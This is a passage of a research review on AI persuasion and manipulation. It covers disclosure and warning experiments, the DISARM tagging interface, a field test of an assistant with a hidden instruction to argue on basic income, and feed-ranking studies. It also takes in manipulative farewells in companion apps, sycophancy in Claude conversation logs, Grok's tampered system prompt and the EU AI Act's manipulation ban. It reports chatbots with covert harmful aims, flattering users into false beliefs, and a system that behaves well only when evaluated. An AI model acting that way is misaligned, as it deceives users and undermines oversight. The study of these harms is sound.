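The identity banner had no detectable effect. Both warnings made people trust the chatbot less, consider it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but they felt just as understood and cared for. Neither warning reliably changed how much people thought they had been in the right, or how willing they were to apologise and make amends.

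The evidence that the warnings failed is less firm than the title suggests. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance to count a label as ineffective only if the 95% confidence interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. By that standard, the longest warning was ineffective at increasing people's willingness to make amends, since the interval allowed an improvement of at most 0.09. The result was inconclusive for people's belief that they were in the right, where the intervals allowed reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20. The estimated reductions were 0.08 and 0.09, not much smaller than some of the changes in trust. Everyone talked to the flattering chatbot, so the experiment also can't show how much influence it had for a warning to remove.

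### Noticing the tailoring

People sometimes recognise a technique without any warning. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 American investors to rank three drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with a chatbot and rank them again. The chatbot defended one of the six possible rankings, assigned by the software, as its own judgement. For half of the participants, it tailored its arguments to their age, job, income, household and values. It used the same evidence about the companies with everyone.

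The tailoring raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, and moved rankings closer to the chatbot's. People noticed the tailoring, rating how far the advice drew on their own situation at 5.57 on a seven-point scale, against 3.39 without it. They also felt more influenced (5.20 against 4.46). But the researchers found no reliable change in how trustworthy, intelligent or correct people thought the chatbot was. Rahman and colleagues conclude that recognising influence is different from resisting it.

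Recognizing the tailoring clearly didn't cancel its effect, though it may have reduced it. To test this, the researchers would have needed a group who received the same tailoring without noticing it. Participants who changed their rankings were not necessarily making a mistake. A thirty-year-old has more time to recover from a loss than a retired person, and a chatbot that points this out may be giving her a good reason to change her ranking.

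Participants also did not know that the software had assigned the chatbot's favoured ranking in advance, which an intent disclosure would have revealed. The screen showed them that ranking next to their own, but they had little reason to doubt that it came from analysis. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can notice personalisation and still be swayed by it, but weak evidence about how they would respond to learning that an adviser had a fixed agenda.

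### Flags during the conversation

An interface called DISARM points out manipulative tactics during a conversation and explains them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an experiment with 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for advice on an everyday matter, such as whether to trust companies with their data. They chose from topics on which a survey had found their beliefs weak and uncertain. The researchers gave the chatbot, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a hidden, harmful aim related to the topic. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. It could use 17 manipulative tactics, including flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority.

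About half the participants saw an ordinary chat throughout. For the others, a notice appeared in the middle of the screen after the chatbot's third reply. It warned that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure in the latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social). It also tagged earlier replies, so people could see that the manipulation had begun while the conversation still seemed normal.

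After a short tutorial, a small tag appeared under each reply in which the chatbot used a tactic. Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant phrase and showed the tactic's name, a one-sentence explanation of how it might work on the reader, and the hidden aim it might serve. A summary in the style of a nutrition label showed how many replies contained manipulation and ended with a note on what a better assistant would have done. An earlier version kept a detailed panel open beside the chat, but the people who tried it found the panel overwhelming and rarely used it.

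On a 100-point scale, participants without the interface moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting. Those with the interface moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was about 8 to 16 points. Participants with the interface also thought the chatbot was less ethical and its advice more biased, and they were less inclined to act on that advice.

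Few of them confronted the chatbot. They showed no resistance in 40.5% of their messages. They challenged its motives in only 4.6%, and disputed its claims about six times as often. The apparent protection did not depend on everyone resisting, although people who resisted less tended to move further towards the chatbot's aim.

Some of the 78% may arise because people are reluctant to report that a chatbot changed their minds when an interface has repeatedly told them it is manipulating them. The political experiments have the same problem, because they also asked people to rate their own opinions before and after a warning.

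#### How DISARM knew the hidden aim

DISARM had its chatbot write a plan before each reply, in which it chose at most one tactic and one hidden aim. The interface showed users what was in the plan, so the researchers could study the effect of disclosure without first building a reliable detector of manipulation.

They did not measure how often the tags were wrong. The chatbot could have planned to flatter someone and then written a reply without flattery, or manipulated the person in a way that was not in the plan. The main reassurance comes from interviews with 12 people who tried the earlier version. None of them rejected a tag outright, and several said the tags matched what they had already sensed.

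The researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies, and a language model labelled the same replies. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was between 0.35 and 0.49 for the two researchers, but between 0.01 and 0.11 for the model and the researchers, barely better than chance. A better model might do better, but the moderate agreement between the researchers suggests that the categories themselves are hard to apply.

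The experiment can't show whether DISARM would work on a commercial chatbot. A company that manipulates its customers is unlikely to hand over its model's plans, and people might learn to ignore tags that were often wrong. Even an honest company's records might not reveal manipulation. The model that Williams and colleagues trained to encourage bad habits usually justified its advice in its reasoning as good for the user, so an interface that relied on that reasoning could have missed the manipulation.

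*AI Watchdog* (2026), which also concerns interfaces for spotting manipulation in chats, notes that researchers have focused more on identifying manipulative behaviour than on helping users respond to it. Its example is SHIELD, a tool that warns people about manipulative companion apps. SHIELD's developers tested it on artificial single-turn conversations, not with people using the interface.

Part of DISARM might work without access to the chatbot's plans. The researchers tested the opening notice, the tags, the explanations and the summary together, so nobody knows how much each contributed. A general notice needs no detector, and Orchinik and Rand's results suggest it could provide much of the protection, at least against political arguments.

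### Why did some disclosures work and others fail?

| Experiment | What people learned | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | The chatbot would promote some books, and which ones | Before and during | Sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, possibly by chance |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, AI label | They were talking to an AI | Before and during | Almost no difference |
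| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, intent disclosure | The chatbot's aim, method and instructions | Before and during | Persuasion fell by about half |
| Orchinik and Rand | AI can have an agenda and be selective | Before | Persuasion fell by about half |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | The chatbot may agree with users who are wrong | During | Less trust, no reliable change in influence |
| *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* | Which tactics the chatbot used and for what aim | From the third reply | Belief shift fell by 78% |

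The contrast between shopping and politics is probably real, but it may be smaller than it looks. In the bookshop experiments by Salvi and colleagues, the warning and label removed about a sixth of the effect of active persuasion, but given sampling error, the true reduction could be anywhere from nothing to about a third. By the same rough calculation, the reduction from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's intent disclosure could be anywhere from about a third to almost three-quarters.

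More specific disclosures don't seem to work better in general. The bookshop's labels marked every promoted book, while Orchinik and Rand's general warning did not mention the chatbot's aim. Whether a disclosure describes the chatbot's method may matter more. Both political warnings included something about the method, namely that the chatbot might be selective or would use facts to change people's minds. The bookshop disclosed that it would promote certain books, but not that the chatbot's lukewarm remarks about the other books were part of the promotion. A shopper could read the label and still take those remarks at face value, which would also help explain why so many shoppers who saw the labels reported no bias. This can't be the whole explanation, because the warning about flattery described the method quite clearly.

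Timing fits the results less well. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card and DISARM's notice both made people stop and read, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues used only a banner, which is easy to ignore during an upsetting conversation. But the bookshop also warned people in advance, and DISARM's notice worked despite coming after three replies. None of these teams randomly varied when the same disclosure appeared.

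The stakes were low in both shopping and politics, since the ebooks were free and the survey answers had no consequences for the people giving them. The two settings differed in whether people had a reason to resist. Someone who learns that a political chatbot is one-sided can go back to her earlier opinion, but a shopper who learns that a book is sponsored may have had no earlier favourite, and the sponsored book may be perfectly good. DISARM is some evidence against this explanation, because it protected people whose initial beliefs were weak. However, it also told them that the chatbot's aim was harmful, which is a much better reason to resist than a "Sponsored" label.

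Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warnings affect how people consciously assess a chatbot, while flattery works through the feeling of being understood. This fits their finding that the warnings reduced trust but not that feeling. Still, warnings can help against some emotional influence. In Orchinik and Rand's first experiment, some chatbots used facts and others emotional appeals, and the researchers found no sign that the warning's effect varied between conditions. Many of the tactics that DISARM exposed were also emotional.

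Flattery may be a special case because it supports what people already want to believe. A person who thought she was right before the conversation will probably still think so even if she ignores everything the chatbot said. A warning does not give her the other side of the story, which she would need to change her mind. Ibrahim and colleagues propose changing the chatbot instead, for example by having it present several perspectives or ask questions before it takes a side.

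The best-supported explanation is that a disclosure helps when people learn from it that the system has its own agenda and that they have a reason to discount its claims. This explains why identity labels do so little, and it is consistent with the strong results in politics and for DISARM. However, the evidence for it comes from comparing experiments that differ in many ways. A better test would use Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card in the bookshop, with the chatbot's actual sales instructions on it.

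### The costs of warning people

A warning can make people doubt good advice as well as bad. Orchinik and Rand measured trust in generative AI before and after the conversation and found that their warnings lowered it by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could be due to chance. That is encouraging, but they did not test whether people also became harder to persuade of things that are true or good for them. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) found that people became less susceptible to persuasive AI after learning about AI by acting out the training of a language model. It acknowledges that this activity might also weaken useful persuasion, such as encouragement to exercise.

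The DISARM experiment leaves the same question open, because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot. With no honest chatbot to compare, the researchers could not tell whether the interface helped people distinguish good advice from bad or just made them suspicious of whatever it tagged. General trust in AI assistants had fallen in both groups by the end, after the researchers had revealed the hidden aim to everyone. The belief that assistants have their users' best interests at heart fell further among people who had used the interface.

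Disclosure may also harm honest persuaders. People who saw Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's intent disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A health authority that openly used a chatbot to promote vaccination might meet the same reaction, while a competitor that hid its aims would avoid it.

Warnings may also become less effective with repetition. Each of these experiments lasted a single session, so the results are a poor guide to how people respond after seeing the same banner many times. People who tried the early version of DISARM considered repeated warnings a potential burden, and *AI Watchdog* points out that frequent interruptions may distract users from the help they came for. Showing fewer warnings would reduce the burden but leave more manipulation unflagged.

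Disclosure can even backfire. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites earlier research in which people felt more pressure to follow advice after learning that they had reason to distrust it. The paper also raises the concern that a protective interface could reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot, when the best response might be to leave. Its experiment required participants to send at least seven messages, so it could not show how many would have left.

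The most serious weakness of intent disclosure is that it usually relies on the company or campaign that wants to influence people. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could quote the chatbot's real instructions because they ran it themselves. A company could publish a harmless-sounding summary instead, or train the behaviour into the model so that there was no instruction to quote. It would have good reason to, because the honest disclosure halved the chatbot's effect and damaged the campaign's reputation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that these disclosures should be binding and open to audit. An auditor would have to compare the stated aim with what the system actually does to its users, which requires evidence from outside the laboratory.

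## Field experiments and records from systems in use

In the laboratory experiments, researchers chose the subject and paid people to discuss it. In ordinary use, a chatbot designed to persuade must either wait for the user to mention something relevant or raise the subject itself and risk seeming odd. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured how much difference this makes.

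### A chatbot with a hidden agenda

The researchers built an assistant with web search, voice and file upload that ran on the models DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used the assistant for four weeks to get accustomed to it. In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

For the next eight weeks, 1,106 people used the ordinary assistant. Another 1,422 used a version with a confidential instruction to argue against participants' views on universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. It was to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally, such as when someone asked about jobs or taxes. The remaining 632 used the ordinary assistant and then, in the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot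 that openly argued against their view.

The hidden campaign moved attitudes 0.034 standard deviations towards the assistant's side, while the single open conversation moved them 0.36, about ten times as much. On a five-point scale, the shifts were 0.05 and 0.49 points. Velez and colleagues also treated a question about a $1,500 monthly payment as a yes-or-no ballot. They estimated that the hidden campaign changed the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

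The experiment could barely detect the hidden campaign's effect. The effect's 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to 0.069, and it counts as statistically significant because the researchers had registered a one-sided test, which checks only for movement towards the chatbot's side. The interval for the ballot question runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. The evidence that any effect was small is therefore much stronger than the evidence that there was one.

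### Why the hidden campaign did so little

The researchers had chosen basic income to give the assistant plenty of opportunities, since few Americans have firm opinions about it and it bears on many everyday subjects. They expected nearly everyone in the hidden-campaign group to come across it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home screen. Even so, the assistant never mentioned basic income to 40% of the group, and the subject came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. Other political subjects would have offered even fewer opportunities, because immigration accounted for only 0.3% of conversations on the platform and abortion for 0.04%.

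A mention was not always an argument, since the assistant sometimes hedged. Among people who completed the final survey, the instruction raised the share who had received at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. The average effect can be split into two parts:

Average effect = share of people reached × average effect on those reached

0.034 ≈ 0.51 × 0.068

This assumes that the instruction affected only people who received such an argument. If rarity were the whole explanation, the effect on those people would have been close to the open conversation's 0.36, but it was 0.068. So rarity explains a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, and the other factor of five is there because the hidden arguments had little effect even on people who received them.

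One likely reason is that the arguments were short. The sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Another likely reason is that their effect had time to fade. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas a hidden argument might have been weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had talked about something relevant in the 24 hours before that survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, twice the overall figure. People chose when to talk about money or work, so this comparison is not randomised, but it is consistent with the effect fading over time.

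In an earlier test on the same platform, in July, the researchers instructed the assistant to praise social media to some participants and give others a balanced account, and paid everyone to discuss the subject. The praise moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, which makes it unlikely that the assistant was simply bad at persuading. The difference fell to 0.10 three weeks later and to 0.03 by the final survey.

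Participants who were expected to give the assistant more openings, judging by their earlier conversations, had more persuasive conversations with it but were not visibly more persuaded. The third expected to give the most openings averaged 1.9 persuasive conversations over eight weeks, compared with 0.8 for the third expected to give the fewest. These numbers are too small to show much about the effect of dozens of conversations.

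### What its users noticed, and how far the result extends

At the end of the eight weeks, people in the hidden-campaign group were more likely than users of the ordinary assistant to say that their assistant felt biased and was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were between 0.11 and 0.13 standard deviations, or little more than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The researchers asked about bias only once, so the experiment can't show whether suspicion grew over time.

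Velez and colleagues conclude that hidden persuasion hurts a company commercially because users who notice it may leave, but the evidence is mixed. The hidden campaign did not measurably reduce people's trust in the assistant or the number of messages they sent. However, they were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, which gave them a reason to keep using it.

The payments and the choice of subject probably made persuasion easier than it would be in practice. But participants had agreed to a study in which they might meet persuasive information, which may have made them more wary. The researchers also kept their instruction mild, whereas a company could have the model raise a subject more often, train the bias into it or have it favour certain sources. The researchers did not measure whether the effect lasted, because they cancelled a follow-up survey when they saw how small it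 was.

The result is also about politics, and may not hold for shopping assistants, whose users raise the subject themselves.

### Feeds: what moved and what did not

Everyone who scrolls through a feed sees its ranking, but the earliest large experiments found no political effects. Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta altered what people saw on Facebook and Instagram. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists four of the changes: fewer reshared posts, fewer posts from like-minded sources, no political advertisements, and a chronological feed. None of them measurably changed polarisation or other political attitudes. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, describes the experiments on reshares and like-minded sources in the same way.

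An experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues gives reason to doubt that these results mean ranking has little influence on politics. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became somewhat more conservative on current issues, but people who switched the other way did not change. An experiment that only turns ranking off, as Meta's did, could therefore miss an effect that had already happened. The accounts people follow may partly explain the difference. After seven weeks on the ranked feed, those who switched to it had followed enough new accounts that the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched. This explanation is uncertain because the two kinds of user had chosen different feeds before the study and may respond differently to the same posts.

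Researchers no longer need a platform's permission to change how its posts are ranked. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension that intercepted the posts X was about to display and sent them to their server. A language model there scored each political post for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democratic rules, and the server returned the feed in a new order.

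The experiment took place in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Americans, and the altered ranking lasted a week. Participants who saw far fewer posts with at least four of the signs ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a 100-degree scale, than a control group did. Those who saw more such posts ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Both confidence intervals came within 0.2 degrees of zero, but chance is a less likely explanation because the opposite changes in ranking had opposite effects. Anger and sadness changed by about four or five points out of 100 while participants were scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards. About 74% of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X.

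Stray and colleagues used the same technique on a larger scale. For six months around the 2024 election, 9,386 people saw Facebook, X and Reddit either as usual or reordered by one of five alternative algorithms. Some of the algorithms ranked constructive posts higher, and one added news from reliable sources. Together they narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt less warmly towards their own.

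| Experiment | What changed | What did not measurably change |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | What people saw | Polarisation and other political attitudes |
| Gauthier and colleagues, ranking switched on | Views on current issues, accounts followed, use of X | Party allegiance, hostility between parties, life satisfaction |
| Gauthier and colleagues, ranking switched off | What people saw | Political views, accounts followed |
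| Piccardi and colleagues | Feelings towards the other party; anger and sadness while scrolling | Emotions afterwards, time on X, likes and reposts |
| Stray and colleagues | Feelings towards the parties; slightly worse experience of the platforms | Well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy, support for political violence |

Selecting posts for their hostility or constructiveness can slightly change how people feel about political parties. Cruder changes, such as showing posts in chronological order, have not had this effect. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, time on the platforms barely changed, rising by about 20 seconds a day on X and falling by about as much on Facebook. A platform could therefore probably reduce hostility a little without losing much business, or increase it without most users realising that anything had changed.

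These results probably also underestimate what a platform could do. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people scroll on their phones. And if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, the people who write posts would adapt to it.

### Companion apps at the moment of goodbye

Field experiments provide little evidence of what companies already do, because the researchers write the instructions or the ranking. Finding that out requires examining the companies' products. The clearest example is the audit of companion apps by De Freitas and colleagues. Its headline figure, that 37% of farewells drew a manipulative reply, leaves out one of the six apps. That app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies in 200 attempts, and including it lowers the rate to 31%.

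The differences between apps are more informative than either average. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, so its rate suggests that a companion app can let users leave without pressing them to stay if its maker wants it to. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About 13% of the manipulative replies described physical restraint, such as a character grabbing the user's arm.

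These results came after only four exchanges with a simulated user, so they show how the apps respond to new users. The apps may respond quite differently to long-term users. On three of the apps, the researchers chose from the popular characters on display, and other characters might behave better or worse.

An audit of this kind can't show how people respond. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. On average, they stayed for another 16 seconds after the neutral reply, 98 seconds after "before you go, I want to say one more thing", and between 42 and 63 seconds after the other four. Curiosity and anger helped explain why people kept writing, but enjoyment did not. In a sample of those who wrote back, three-quarters repeated that they wanted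 to leave.

Exposure to these replies is also limited, because many people close an app without saying goodbye. The researchers found farewells in 11.5% of 20,810 real conversations on Flourish and in 23% of a smaller set from Cleverbot, an older chatbot. If users of the other five apps say goodbye about as often, and those apps respond as they did in the audit, between 4% and 9% of conversations would contain a manipulative farewell. That is more often than basic income came up in the hidden campaign, and the user's goodbye gives the app a natural opening.

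### Conversations that may undermine judgement

Companies can study real conversations on a scale that outsiders can't. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Anthropic, used the company's models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations in which users risked coming away with false beliefs, handing moral judgements over to Claude, or letting it make personal decisions for them.

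Severe cases of the first kind, such as Claude confirming a delusion, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. Users with false beliefs often looked for agreement, and Claude gave it emphatically, with words like "CONFIRMED". These beliefs seldom began with something Claude invented. Most of this is closer to sycophancy than to covert steering, and the user often takes the lead.

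Sharma and colleagues say these figures measure the "potential" for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what the person did next. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that a user had actually adopted or acted on a false belief, and most of these users expressed no regret. In 0.018%, they found signs that a user had done something they regretted or that didn't feel like their own action. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me".

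The logs have no comparison group, so if a user ends a friendship after Claude agrees that the friend is spying on her, the logs can't show whether she would have ended it anyway.

Rare events are also difficult to count. The researchers report that the classifier came within one step of human ratings on a four-level scale more than 95% of the time. Even so, if it wrongly marked just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, false alarms would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076% marked severe. The count also misses some cases, because the initial filter discarded roughly a tenth of the relevant conversations.

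Among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers can't tell whether the cause was the models, the users or a change in who gave ratings. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Williams and colleagues had produced the same pattern with simulated users, and this evidence from real users makes their warning about training on such ratings harder to dismiss as an artefact of simulation.

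### Grok's unprompted politics

Most chatbot conversations are private, but Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, also replies to people publicly on X. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, it kept bringing up the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. SpaceDaily reported that when a user asked about these replies, Grok said its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the subject.

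A chatbot's account of its own motives is weak evidence, but xAI confirmed part of Grok's. The company said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI admitting that the change had bypassed its review process. xAI promised to publish the prompts and set up 24-hour monitoring. The Decoder (2025) points out that the company had given a similar explanation for an incident in February. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes how xAI removed another instruction in July after Grok began producing toxic posts.

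The episode shows how easily one edit can change what a chatbot tells a very large number of people. It is much weaker evidence about persuasion, because the reports describe what Grok wrote, not whether anyone believed it. People noticed quickly because the edit was so clumsy. If it had affected only answers to questions about South Africa, much as the hidden campaign on basic income was limited to economics, no single reply would have looked strange. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors regularly put the same questions to chatbots and look for changes in the answers. This could catch a sudden edit to the instructions, but would be less useful for detecting a slant present from the start.

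### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment | The effect of a persuasive exchange that is certain to take place | How often such exchanges happen |
| Field experiment | The average effect in near-ordinary use, including on people the influence never reaches | Rare but severe harm, and what companies actually do |
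| Audit | What a product does in a standard situation | How real users respond |
| Conversation logs | What real users and the system write to each other | What would have happened otherwise, and usually what happened next |

The laboratory and field results on political chatbots are compatible, because a chatbot can be very persuasive in a debate and have almost no influence in everyday use. The field figure is the better guide for a general assistant with a political slant, while the laboratory figure is the better guide for a product designed to influence users on the subject they come to it for.

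Logs are most valuable for harms too rare to appear in an experiment. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. Something that seriously harms one user in 100,000 would harm at least 7,000 of them. A field experiment with 3,160 participants would have about a 3% chance of including anyone harmed, and one such person would hardly change the average result.

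### Small effects on many people

Suppose a state has ten million voters, three million of them use the same assistant, and the assistant quietly changes the votes of 1% of its users. Those 30,000 votes would move from one side to the other, changing the margin by 60,000, or 0.6% of all votes. Some elections, though not most, are decided by less than that.

Stray and colleagues make a similar argument about their 1.5-degree effect. One-off sessions designed to reduce hostility between parties have an average effect of 5.4 degrees, but only among people who attend, whereas a change to a feed reaches all its users and can continue indefinitely.

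However, multiplying the effect also multiplies its uncertainty. The 1% is the estimate for the hidden campaign on basic income, and its confidence interval of −1.6 to 3.7 points corresponds to a range from 48,000 votes lost to 111,000 gained.

The calculation also assumes that the assistant pushes everyone the same way. In the experiment, it argued against each person's own view. A real campaign for basic income would have little to gain from people who already supported it. About 40% of participants were opposed or neutral at the start, and if the same were true of the state's voters, the 30,000 votes would shrink to about 12,000. An assistant arguing against basic income could cancel many of those, and the effect of arguments made in June might have worn off by November.

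Some harms can't be usefully added up across people. In the companion experiment, the manipulative farewells kept people for about 44 seconds longer than the neutral one. Over ten million farewells, this comes to about 14 years of human time, yet if everyone's delay is close to the average, nobody loses even a minute. The same total and average could also come from a small number of people who stay for hours when they badly need to sleep, which would be a serious harm.

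## How the EU AI Act bans harmful manipulation

The EU AI Act bans manipulation only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, so it matters whether a companion app delays every user by a few seconds or keeps a few of them up all night. The ban has two parts, both in Article 5, which lists the prohibited practices. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both have applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks either one risks the Act's highest fine, up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

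### From subliminal messages to manipulation

The Commission's April 2021 draft was much narrower. It would have banned AI systems that used subliminal techniques to distort a person's behaviour in a way that caused or was likely to cause physical or psychological harm. A parallel rule would have protected people made vulnerable by age or disability. The first rule would not have covered the bookshop chatbot that Salvi and colleagues tested, because shoppers could read every word it wrote. Nor would it have covered a chatbot that persuaded people to hand over their savings, unless they also suffered physical or psychological harm.

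The European Parliament proposed a wider ban in June 2023. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* credits Parliament's amendments with most of the changes in the final text, including the addition of economic harm.

| | Commission's draft, 2021 | Final text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
| Intent | The system distorts behaviour on purpose | Distortion is the objective or merely the effect |
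| Kind of harm | Physical or psychological | Any kind, if significant |
| Who is harmed | A person | A person or a group |
| Grounds of vulnerability | Age, disability | Age, disability, social or economic situation |

The final text, though, has two requirements that the draft lacked. The harm must be significant, and the technique must have impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision.

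### Which techniques count

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divides point (a) into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. A company places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
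4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A plausible causal link must also connect the technique, the distortion and the harm, which the Future of Privacy Forum counts as a fifth condition. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The condition about marketing and use is easy to meet. It covers providers and deployers, so the company that builds a manipulative chatbot and the retailer that installs it may each be responsible for their own part.

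The Act does not define any of the three kinds of technique. The European Commission describes subliminal techniques as those that work without people's conscious awareness, such as images flashed too briefly to notice or words masked by other sounds. The Commission also includes misdirection, in which a system draws attention to one thing so that people miss another, and techniques whose workings or effects people don't understand. Taken literally, the last category would cover most recommender systems, so in practice the other conditions have to limit the ban.

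Purposefully manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological weaknesses or a person's circumstances. The Commission's examples include background sounds that make users anxious and messages tailored to someone's personal data. Under Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the ban also covers attempts to influence people that they notice but cannot resist. The Act therefore does not follow philosophers who define manipulation as hidden influence.

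Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The Commission's examples include a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to obtain money and a system that learns to recognise when someone is evaluating it and behaves well only then. A chatbot's ordinary factual errors may fall outside the ban, especially if the provider has warned users about them, has built in safeguards and does not offer the chatbot for sensitive uses such as health or elections.

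### No human need intend it

On the Commission's reading, an AI system can "purposefully" deploy manipulative techniques that neither the provider nor the deployer intended, although the word suggests that somebody must have a purpose. The system may have picked up the techniques from examples in its training data, for which the Commission cites Carroll and colleagues, or learned them because they earned good ratings from users, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

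The same applies to the distortion of behaviour, where either the company's intention or the effect alone is enough. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot designed to promote exercise. If the chatbot exploits some users' weaknesses and pushes them to train without rest or water, and a heart attack is a foreseeable result, the ban applies even though the provider wanted to make people healthier.

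The ban has an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided that the company has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The Commission doesn't explain how to tell incidental manipulation from learned manipulation. In a doubtful case, the outcome will probably depend on what the company could have foreseen and how it responded. This comes close to the standard of carelessness that some philosophers favour for systems that learn. It also removes much of the advantage of not testing for manipulation, because a company is held to what it could reasonably have foreseen even if it ran no tests.

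### What it means to distort a decision

A technique materially distorts behaviour only if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they would not otherwise have taken. The European Commission interprets "appreciably" to mean substantially, which excludes minor influences. It adds that to make an informed decision, people must know their options, the risks and benefits of each, and "the possible effects of the AI system on their behaviour".

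That last item goes well beyond an explanation of the output. A shopper could know everything about a book and still not make an informed decision, because she doesn't realise how the chatbot's unenthusiastic remarks about the other books influence her. The experiments suggest that hardly anyone recognises this kind of influence. If that lack of knowledge were enough, almost every feed and chatbot would meet the condition, so the more sensible reading is that the technique itself must have reduced the person's understanding. A chatbot does this if it hides its sales instructions, but not merely because its users have only a vague idea of how language models work.

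Authorities also need to know whose decision to consider. The Commission borrows its standard from the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against misleading and aggressive selling. That directive uses the "average consumer", someone reasonably well informed, observant and careful. Courts judge how such a person would typically react, without requiring proof that a certain percentage of customers were misled. In *Compass Banca* (November 2024), the Court of Justice accepted that even this average consumer may have cognitive biases.

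For point (a), authorities should ask how the technique is likely to affect an average member of the group the system targets. If the system tailors its messages so closely that an average is meaningless, they may examine its effect on particular individuals instead.

The Commission also borrows the directive's standard of proof. An authority has to show only that the technique is capable of changing behaviour, not that it did. This makes the ban much easier to enforce, since even a good experiment can rarely establish that a chatbot changed one shopper's decision. But point (a) requires the technique to cause people to take a decision "that they would not have otherwise taken", which could support a stricter reading. If the Court of Justice adopted one, authorities would have to prove that the technique changed individual people's decisions.

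### Harm and its cause

The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Act doesn't say how much is significant, and the European Commission lists factors to weigh case by case:

- how severe and intense the harm is
- how many people it affects
- how vulnerable they are
- how long it lasts and whether it is reversible
- whether it combines with other harms or builds up over time

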